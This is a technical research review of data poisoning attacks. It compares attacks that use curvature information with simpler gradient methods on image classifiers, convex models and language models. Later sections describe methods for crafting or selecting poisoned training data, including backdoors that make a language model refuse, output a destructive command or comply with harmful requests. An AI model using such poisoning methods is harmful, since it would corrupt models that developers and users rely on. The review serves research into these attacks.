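Leaving out the inverse Hessian speeds up the attacker's update much more than it speeds up the attack as a whole. A default round of TGDA takes the equivalent of about 40 training steps: 20 for the attacker's update and 20 for retraining the simulated victim. If an update without the inverse Hessian took the equivalent of two training steps, the round would take 22, and an attacker could make about 1.8 times as many updates in the same time. Zheng and Li's timings on ResNet-20 showed a similar ratio between MetaPoison and an attack without second derivatives. Most of the remaining time goes into retraining, which gradient matching on a frozen model avoids.

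Whether 1.8 times as many updates make up for a worse direction depends on how long the victim trains. In the earlier two-parameter example, ignoring curvature achieved 20% of the possible increase in the attacker's loss if the victim trained to convergence. In the time needed for one step with the inverse Hessian, the simpler attack would achieve about $1.8 \times 20\% = 36\%$ of that step's increase. If the victim stopped after 21 steps, both directions achieved 77% of the possible increase, so the simpler attack would increase the loss more in the same time.

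This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep moving the poisons. If each pixel may change only slightly, extra updates stop helping once the poisons reach that limit, and a better update direction becomes more valuable. Curvature should therefore matter most when the attacker has plenty of computation but can alter the data very little, and the victim trains for a long time.

### How much a better solver could add in a convex model

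For small convex models, researchers can study how far an attack falls short of the best possible one. This matters for the dispute about derivatives because that gap limits how much a better solver could strengthen the attack.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies this question on eight two-class datasets. The attacker adds points with fixed labels, half in each class, and can choose any feature values between 0 and 1. The attacker's loss is the victim's loss on its clean training data. The victim's training includes a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the parameters, which guarantees exactly one minimum.

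Costa and colleagues treat the victim's parameters $w$ as additional variables and require the training gradient to be zero, which avoids retraining the victim for every change in the poisons. Implicit differentiation starts from the same condition, so curvature still enters the problem even though the attacker never writes down a hypergradient.

With 5% poison, the attacks that a standard local solver found from five random starting points lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points on Spambase, 14 on a dataset of universities and 13 on one of banknotes. On five other datasets the drops were below four points. All five runs together took less than a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where they took 68 seconds. Computing time is therefore little reason to avoid using curvature on problems of this size.

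A local solver cannot rule out a better attack elsewhere, so Costa and colleagues rewrote the problem for a global solver, which divides the variables' possible values into smaller and smaller regions and calculates an upper limit on the attacker's loss in each. The main obstacle is the curved function that turns a model's score into a probability. Let $\theta_i$ be the model's score for example $i$, signed so that a positive value means a mistake. The example's loss is $\phi(\theta_i) = \log(1+e^{\theta_i})$, and its contribution to the training gradient depends on the slope of that loss, $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$. The solver must enforce this relation between $\alpha_i$ and $\theta_i$ for every example.

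The reformulation uses a second function, $\phi^*(\alpha) = \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$, and the inequality

$$\phi(\theta) + \phi^*(\alpha) - \alpha\theta \ \ge\ 0 .$$

The left side is zero only when $\alpha$ is the correct slope. At $\theta = 0$, for instance, the correct slope is 0.5 and the left side is zero, while a wrong value of 0.9 makes it about 0.37. If the sum over all examples is at most zero, every term must be zero and every slope must be correct. The zero-gradient condition also implies that $\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i = -2\lambda\|w\|^2$, so the solver can replace all the curved equations with one constraint:

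$$\sum_i \big[\phi(\theta_i) + \phi^*(\alpha_i)\big] + 2\lambda\|w\|^2 \ \le\ 0 .$$

This constraint is convex, which makes it much easier to handle. After a further change of variables, the only remaining non-convex parts are products of two variables, such as $\alpha\theta$ for each poison.

The global solver had an hour for each of 128 runs, covering eight datasets, four budgets and four versions of the problem, and never proved that an attack was optimal. The new formulation found attacks about as strong as the old one but gave much tighter upper limits. The table shows some results for a 5% budget. The accuracy drops are averages for the local solver over five data splits, and the losses come from the global solver on one split.

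| Dataset | Accuracy drop (points) | Best loss found | Upper limit | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 26.0 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.7 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18% |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% |
| College (universities) | 14.4 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23% |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% |

On Spambase, no method of differentiation could raise the attacker's loss more than about 6% above that of the best attack found. The local solver had already come close, averaging a loss of about 908 over its five splits. On Biopsy, the upper limit leaves room for much stronger attacks, but it may be far too high. Three of the four versions of the problem gave the same best loss, 45.55, so there may have been little left to find. The limits rely on numerical calculations and apply only to these fixed labels and a penalty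 with $\lambda = 1$.

A higher loss may not mean more errors either. When the budget on Spambase rose from 5% to 20%, the attacker's average loss increased from about 908 to 998, but the accuracy drop grew only from 26.0 to 26.7 points. An attacker who put more effort into the solver there would mostly increase the loss on examples that the model already got wrong.

Neither Costa and colleagues nor Solla and Royset (2026) compared their attacks with one that ignores curvature. Solla and Royset's *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* uses poisoning as one of three test problems for a new bilevel solver. The victim fits a linear regression with two penalties on its parameters, one of which sets some parameters to exactly zero. The attacker wants to increase the error on a validation set, and can change the recorded outcomes of 100 training examples by a total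 of about 3% of their size.

Following the hypergradient raised the validation error from 8.48 to 16.8, about three times the increase from the best of 2,000 random changes, which raised it to 11.3. With 100 outcomes to change at once, random changes rarely work well together, so any reasonable gradient might have beaten them. The result supports using a derivative but doesn't show that the derivative has to include curvature.

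In a second comparison, Solla and Royset tested how much derivative information is enough. The way the trained parameters respond to the data changes abruptly whenever one of them becomes zero, so a hypergradient computed at a single point can be misleading. The solver therefore computes it at several nearby points in each round. The theory requires 101 points for this problem, but five gave a validation error of 17.0, no worse than the 16.8 with 101, and took 2.9 seconds instead of 34.3. The results are averages over five artificial datasets, and the pattern held for training sets of 50 to 250 examples.

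### Exact metagradients against gradient cancelling

The strongest result for differentiating through training comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who used REPLAY to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of the training images. For comparison, they mention that a single-layer network trained on the unaltered data reaches 83%. In their tests, gradient cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

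In its original tests, gradient cancelling had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points with a 3% budget. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that poisons be valid images, with every pixel in the permitted range. That requirement weakens the attack, but on MNIST it had removed only about half the damage to logistic regression and two-fifths of the damage to the convolutional network, much less than a fall from nearly 14 points to less than one. The requirement may matter more on CIFAR-10, or the choice of target parameters and the victim's training procedure may have contributed.

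The two attacks differ in their objectives as well as their derivatives. Gradient cancelling tries to reach a chosen set of parameters. If valid images cannot produce the gradient this requires, the attack falls short, and its loss does not direct it towards a different bad model that valid images could reach. The metagradient attack has no fixed target, so it can still increase the loss on held-out images when limits on pixel values restrict its search.

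TGDA optimises a loss on held-out data too, so comparing it with the metagradient attack comes nearer to comparing derivatives. TGDA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points with a 3% budget, about 8 points less than the metagradient attack achieved with 2.5%. But the metagradient attack had other advantages:

- The attacker could change the labels. Wrong labels alone do little damage to ResNet-18, but they may help when the attacker optimises the pixels at the same time.
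- It adjusted every pixel directly instead of relying on a generator.
- It started from new random parameters in each round, so its poisons had to work on many different models.
- The victim used a training procedure that Engstrom and colleagues had modified to make the metagradients more useful.

The last advantage is the only one they removed in a separate test. They added the finished poisons to the training set of a model trained with a standard procedure, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop of 10.2 points is fairer to compare with TGDA's 5.54, because a real attacker doesn't choose how the victim trains.

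The metagradients were exact for the modified training procedure, which used a different type of pooling, placed its normalisation layers differently and scaled down the network's output. They were only approximate for the standard procedure, yet about 70% of the damage remained. Most of the attack's strength therefore required only the derivative of a complete training run that resembled the victim's.

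One could separate the effect of the derivative from that of the objective by rerunning the metagradient attack with the same held-out loss, freedom over labels and pixels, and new starts, but differentiating through only the last few training steps. If the damage stayed close to 14 points, the objective and the repeated retraining would account for most of it. If the damage fell towards TGDA's level, that would be strong evidence that differentiating through the whole run makes the attack stronger.

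### When curvature has helped

The case for using curvature information is strongest when an attacker wants to lower general accuracy, optimises the loss on held-out data, and keeps retraining the simulated victim as the poisons change. Both TGDA and the metagradient attack work this way. TGDA's inverse Hessian was almost useless when the simulated victim was kept at the parameters it had learned from clean data. In small convex models, local solvers that account for the victim's response also find damaging poisons within seconds, so an attacker gains little by leaving curvature out.

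The case for using curvature is much weaker in targeted attacks on neural networks, where gradient matching has been more successful than MetaPoison with far less computation. Even in attacks on general accuracy, gradient matching, which uses no inverse Hessian, did more damage than TGDA. To beat gradient matching by using curvature, an attacker probably has to follow the victim's training much more closely than TGDA does, as the metagradient attack did by differentiating through a complete training run.

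## Can curvature be computed well enough in deep networks and language models?

The metagradient attack differentiated through a complete training run, but the victim was a small image network trained for 12 epochs. For larger models, attackers usually approximate the curvature instead, and most approximations start from implicit differentiation. Their accuracy depends on how closely a real network meets the conditions under which the implicit differentiation formula is exact.

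### Where implicit differentiation breaks down

The formula assumes that training has converged, that the minimum is isolated (no nearby parameters fit equally well) and that the Hessian has an inverse there. Deep networks can violate all three assumptions.

A network that classifies every training example correctly can usually lower its cross-entropy further by making its outputs larger. Without a penalty on the parameters, there may be no minimum to converge to. For a model with one parameter $w$ and training loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, the loss and its curvature both keep shrinking as $w$ grows. The inverse curvature is about 150 at $w=5$ and about 22,000 at $w=10$, so the attacker's answer depends mostly on when training stopped.

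Minima are often not isolated either. Suppose a two-layer network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its training loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair whose product is 1 is a minimum, including $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$. At $(1,1)$ the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with curvature 2 in the direction where $a$ and $b$ grow together and curvature 0 where one grows as the other shrinks. A matrix with a zero curvature has no inverse. Networks of ReLUs have the same freedom, because doubling the parameters that feed a unit and halving the weights on its output changes nothing.

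Before training converges, some curvatures can also be negative. At $a=b=0.5$ in the same example, they are 0.75 and −0.25. The inverse Hessian then reverses the part of the attacker's gradient that lies along the direction of negative curvature, as if training moved uphill in that direction. Conjugate gradient can also fail, because it tries to minimise a quadratic that has no minimum when a curvature is negative.

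### Damping and the Gauss–Newton Hessian

Methods for large networks commonly repair the Hessian in two steps. They first replace it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For cross-entropy and squared error, $G$ has no negative curvatures. In the example at $a=b=0.5$, this changes the curvatures from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.5 and 0.

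Zero still has no inverse, so the second step is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. If one training example gets slightly more weight and $g$ is the gradient of its loss, the estimated change in the parameters is proportional to

$$d = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1} g .$$

This $d$ is also the exact minimum of

$$g\cdot d + \tfrac12\, d^{\top} G\, d + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2 .$$

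The first term rewards a lower loss on the reweighted example. The second penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data, and the third penalises moving far from the trained parameters. A damped influence function therefore describes a small adjustment to a trained model. A victim who retrains from random parameters has no such penalty and may reach very different parameters.

### Factoring the curvature with EK-FAC

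Even after these repairs, $G$ is too large to store for a big network. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) makes it manageable by treating each layer separately and using the structure of a layer's gradient.

For one example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's curvature is an average, over examples, of products of entries of $a$ and $s$. The approximation replaces this average of products with a product of averages, so it needs only the matrices

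$$A = \text{mean}(a a^{\top}), \qquad S = \text{mean}(s s^{\top}).$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each.

To multiply a gradient by the damped inverse, the attacker arranges it as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the weights. With $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ for the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and $\Lambda$ for the table of estimated curvatures along the combined directions, the result is

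$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}\, V\, Q_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top},$$

where the division is entry by entry. The attacker rotates the gradient, divides each entry by its damped curvature and rotates back. Once the eigenvectors are available, this takes a few matrix multiplications instead of hundreds of iterations of conjugate gradient.

The "eigenvalue correction" applies to the entries of $\Lambda$. For a layer with a single weight and two examples, one with $a^2=1$ and $s^2=9$ and the other with $a^2=9$ and $s^2=1$, the average of the products is 9, but the product of the averages is $5\times5=25$. EK-FAC keeps the easily computed eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each one directly, which gives 9.

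The errors from separating the layers remain. In the two-layer example, $a$ and $b$ belong to different layers, so at $(1,1)$ a layerwise approximation gives each a curvature of 1 and omits the interaction between them. For a gradient of $(1,1)$, the exact Gauss–Newton answer is $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the layerwise answer is $(1,1)$, so the predicted movement is twice as large as it should be.

### How well influence estimates hold up

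Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates approximate what they called the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the result of retraining without an example. This function is a more general version of the penalised adjustment above, in which the model starts from its trained parameters and is penalised for changing its other outputs or moving far from those parameters.

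This was partly good news for attackers. When a victim fine-tunes a model whose parameters the attacker knows, the result is close to the small adjustment from those parameters that the attacker computes. That computation doesn't estimate what happens when the victim trains from scratch.

Later results on larger models have been mixed. *Delta-Influence*, which uses influence functions to find poisons after an attack, reports that EK-FAC and a related method called TRAK often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples responsible. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the training data behind unintended behaviours and found that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions while running over 20 times faster. Both results concern finding influential data, which is easier to check than crafting it,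 and neither suggests that the inverse Hessian is worth the time it takes to compute.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test in language models. An influence function predicts what happens when one training example gets slightly more or less weight, so the researchers changed the weights of training examples when fine-tuning four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They studied abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their predicted effect on abstention, then took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and doubled its weight or deleted it.

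The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights showed no steady relation between the size of the change and its effect. The researchers kept the data order fixed in every run, so reshuffling cannot explain the failure. But a change of this size is far from infinitesimal, so the experiment tests both the estimated derivative and the assumption that it predicts the effects of larger changes.

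Rewriting the same examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with abstentions, the models abstained more, and when they replaced them with confident answers, the models abstained less. Rewriting influence-selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. The influence scores had identified useful examples to change, even though they were poor predictors of the effect of reweighting. An attacker could therefore use approximate curvature to help choose which data to alter, but still do better to write the new content by other means.

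### When exact derivatives are no help

Differentiating through every training step avoids the convergence and invertibility assumptions, but when Engstrom and colleagues did this with REPLAY on standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation.

Repeated multiplication can cause this. Each training step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ the curvature. With $\eta=0.5$ and $h=-0.4$, the factor is 1.2. If that curvature persisted, the effect would grow about 83 million times in 100 steps, and in fewer than 500 steps the accumulated multiplier would exceed the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

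A finite derivative can also be useless if the loss fluctuates so rapidly that its slope at one point doesn't show the overall trend. Suppose the attacker's loss depends on a pixel value $z$ as $z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$. Over longer distances the loss rises by about 1 per unit of $z$, but its slope at a single point can be anything from −9 to 11. An attacker who measures a slope of −9 will move the pixel the wrong way, and a more accurate derivative would not help.

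Engstrom and colleagues measure this problem with a quantity they call metasmoothness. Let $F(z)$ be the loss of a model trained on data $z$, and let $v$ be a direction in which to perturb the data. For a small $h$, here a distance instead of a curvature, the slope over a short interval is

$$\Delta(z) = \frac{F(z+hv)-F(z)}{h},$$

and the metasmoothness at $z$ in the direction $v$ is

$$\left|\frac{\Delta(z+hv)-\Delta(z)}{h}\right| .$$

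Despite the name, a low value means a smooth loss. Calculating it takes three training runs and no metagradients. With $h=0.1$, losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give two slopes of 1 and a value of 0, while losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 give slopes of 1 and −2 and a value of 30.

In practice the researchers used a version that compares the trained parameters instead of the loss. They checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction during both halves of the perturbation. They counted agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, then averaged the results, weighting each parameter by the size of its net change. The score runs from −1 to 1, and in this version a high value means smooth training. For example, if one parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 and another from 0 to 0.3 to 0.2, the weights are two-thirds and one-third, and the score is 1/3.

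They then tried different ways of training ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, perturbing the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard procedures scored badly. Several changes raised the score:

- making the network wider;
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, before the activation function instead of after it;
- scaling down the network's final output, by a factor of 10 in the poisoning experiment.

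Batch size also mattered. The poisoning experiment replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change in the data can change which value is passed on.

A higher score strongly predicted how far the attacker could raise the validation loss by following metagradients. In the poisoning experiment, the modified procedure was only slightly less accurate on clean data than the standard one (92.4% versus 92.8%).

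The poisons still cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% when the victim was trained in the ordinary, non-smooth way. An attacker can therefore make the surrogate smooth enough to differentiate and still harm a victim that isn't smooth. However, the experiment covers only one dataset and two closely related procedures, and a different architecture could be harder to poison.

For language models, the evidence on metagradients comes from improving training data rather than corrupting it. Engstrom and colleagues used them to choose among 270,679 examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They compared the results with training on all the data and with LESS, an earlier selection method that compares gradients without an inverse Hessian. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy was 36.7% with metagradients and 35.2% with either alternative. On MMLU, a test of general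 knowledge, it was 42.5% with metagradients, 41.8% with LESS and 41.2% with all the data. The gains are small, and the researchers saw signs of overfitting because they were tuning very many choices on a few target examples. Still, the results show that derivatives through training can carry useful information at this model size.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, uses the same kind of derivative for prediction. According to *Small edits, large models* (2026), it backpropagates through the full training process to estimate what would change if a developer removed a document. The MAGIC paper's subtitle calls this "near-optimal" data attribution. If that is right, ordinary influence functions make large errors mainly because of their approximations, since a derivative taken through the actual training run predicts much better.

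### Infusion: editing documents with approximate curvature

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to build a poisoning attack and tests it on images and text. The attacker has a surrogate model and a sample of similar training data, and may edit 100 to 200 existing documents. The edits are meant to change a chosen behaviour without adding explicit examples of it.

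Let $m(w)$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of a wrong class for one image. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker computes $v = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_w m$ once, using EK-FAC.
2. Influence scores identify the 100 training examples that most hold the behaviour back.
3. The attacker changes each selected example $x$ repeatedly in the direction $-\tfrac1n\nabla_x\big(\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x,w)\cdot v\big)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, within a limit on the size of the change.
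4. The model resumes training from a late checkpoint with the edited examples in place of the originals.

The direction in step 3 is the hypergradient with an approximate inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang took the same approach on a small scale in 2017. In a task with only two classes, dogs and fish, they flipped the model's predictions on 77% of test images by altering two training images per test image. They computed the curvature exactly and retrained only the final layer, so the formula suited their setting much better than it would suit a full network.

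Rosser and colleagues ran 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, using each of the ten classes as the target for each of 200 test images. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by 23 percentage points on average. The model chose the target class in 10% of trials before the attack and 37% after it. The attack changed the prediction to the target class in 547 of the 1,800 trials where the model had not already chosen it, or about 30%.

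Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes mattered. Infusion beat replacing one influential example with a mislabelled copy of the test image. Replacing all 100 examples this way raised the target probability more than Infusion did, but a person checking labels would easily spot the copies. None of these baselines follows a gradient without curvature, so the comparison cannot show what EK-FAC contributed.

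The damping in these experiments was very light, with $\lambda=10^{-8}$, so the inverse Hessian gives a direction with no curvature a weight of 100 million. In the earlier formula for unrolled training, the weight of such a direction is the step size times the number of steps, which is 28 for one epoch here (about 2,800 steps of size 0.01). In theory, the inverse Hessian therefore badly overstated how far the victim could move in flat directions. The attack still worked, perhaps because little of the useful gradient lay along those directions.

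The retraining conditions also favoured the attacker. The victim resumed from the ninth of ten epochs, at parameters the attacker knew, and trained for one more epoch. This is close to the small adjustment that a damped influence function describes. Rosser and colleagues also restarted from earlier checkpoints and retrained from scratch, and the effect generally shrank as retraining grew longer. Poisons transferred between the residual network and a plain convolutional one, but weakly and only for some pairs of classes. The published comparison shows the best result from three test images for each pair, so typical transfer was probably weaker.

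The attack did much less on text. The researchers first trained small transformers to apply a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, and tried to make them use a different shift from the one in the prompt. In one example, the target shift gained more than any other, but the model still strongly preferred the correct answer. Across 1,517 trials, the attack mainly strengthened the model's existing tendencies. The attacker also altered the numerical representations of the letters directly, which someone who can only submit text could not do.

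A more realistic test used an eight-million-parameter language model trained on 2.12 million children's stories. The attacker tried to make the model write one animal's name where it would normally write another. The attacker now had to replace whole tokens (words or word fragments), so a derivative that describes tiny changes had to guide large ones. The test changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories, then reran the last 1,000 training steps. The target animal's probability rose more than the other animals' did, but it exceeded the original animal's at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

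Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues describe Infusion's effects as diminishing "under longer training on transformers and language models". This claim goes beyond the published test, which varied retraining length only for CIFAR-10. The language-model effects were small even after the short run, so longer retraining could not have reduced them much.

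### Choosing poison sets by trial

Choosing which ready-made poisons to use is an easier problem for an attacker than crafting them. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Pick Your Poison*, using backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They tried to make a trigger cause the model to refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. In the smaller version of each experiment, the attacker picked two to five poisons from a pool of 800 or 900 and mixed them with 100 or 200 clean examples for fine-tuning.

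The choice of poisons could move the success rate from 3% to 80% when the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisons were held fixed. This choice is therefore important, at least for fine-tuning with very few poisons, and the earlier result that about 250 documents are enough for a backdoor does not account for it.

Their method, SAILS, uses no curvature and no gradients from the victim. The attacker fine-tunes the model on 500 random poison sets and measures how likely each resulting model is to give the backdoor response. The attacker then trains a small language model to predict this likelihood from the text of a set. The small model scores 500,000 new sets, and the attacker tests ten of them by fine-tuning and adds the results to the small model's training data. After 1,500 fine-tuning runs, the success rates were 72% for refusal, 92% for the command and 67% for compliance.

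Muhamed and colleagues report an average lead of 30 percentage points over the strongest influence-based methods, although the success rates in their main comparison give about 33. Those methods had only ten fine-tuning runs each. When the researchers gave the best of them 1,500 runs as well, its average success rate rose to 56% and the lead shrank to 21 points. Picking the best of 1,500 random sets also averaged 56%, so influence scores gave no average benefit with that many trials. They helped with refusal (58% against 39% for random sets) but hurt on the other two tasks.

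Better derivatives would solve only part of this problem. The influence-based methods add up a score for each poison, but poisons interact. In the refusal task, an attacker who built a set one example at a time, testing every option, had a success rate of 0% with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%. Muhamed and colleagues point out that improved influence estimates, such as MAGIC's, cannot remove this error because they still score examples separately. Attacks that recompute their gradient as the whole set changes, such as the metagradient attack, can respond to some of these interactions.

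Optimising an inaccurate score harder can weaken the attack. On SmolLM-360M, a smaller language model, the researchers enlarged the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000. TRAK found sets with higher scores, but the success rate of the best of its ten top-ranked sets fell from 36% to 16%. SAILS improved from 60% to 68%. Both methods tested their top choices by fine-tuning, but only SAILS had learned to score whole sets and used the test results to correct its scores.

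SAILS also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could access only through a fine-tuning service. With 200 trial runs it achieved 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. With this access, an attacker can't obtain the gradients or the Hessian, so the accuracy of curvature estimates is irrelevant.

Its weakness is that it is sensitive to how the victim trains the model. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poisons, success fell to 0% if the victim computed each gradient on all the data at once. With ordinary mini-batches, it reached up to 71% in individual runs. The search is also slow, taking about 75 hours on one high-end GPU for 1,500 of the smaller runs.

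### The same language model with and without curvature

*Pick Your Poison* does contain a comparison of scores that use curvature with scores that don't, on the same language model and for the same goal. The gradient dot product measures how far a poison's training gradient points in the direction that makes the backdoor response more likely. The influence function takes the same product but puts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. TRAK compresses the gradients into a few hundred random combinations and estimates the curvature there from clean examples. For each method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the ten highest-scoring sets and kept the best. The success rates were:

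| Method | Uses curvature | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | No | 19% | 58% | 0% |
| Gradient cosine | No | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| Influence function | Yes | 38% | 52% | 0% |
| TRAK | Yes | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| Average random set | No | 4% | 39% | 28% |

Adding the inverse Hessian to the dot product doubled the success rate for refusal, lowered it slightly for the command and didn't change it for compliance. For compliance, the sets chosen by all four scores did worse than an average random set. Each figure is for one selected set, and a single poison can change the success rate by tens of points, so small differences mean little. The refusal result is some evidence that curvature can help with selection, but the results are too inconsistent to show a general advantage.

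The attacker also only selected these poisons from finished texts. Neither *Pick Your Poison* nor *Infusion* compares poisons crafted with and without curvature on the same language model. Replacing $v$ with the plain gradient $\nabla_w m$ in step 3 of Infusion, while keeping the same documents and allowing changes of the same size, would provide that comparison.
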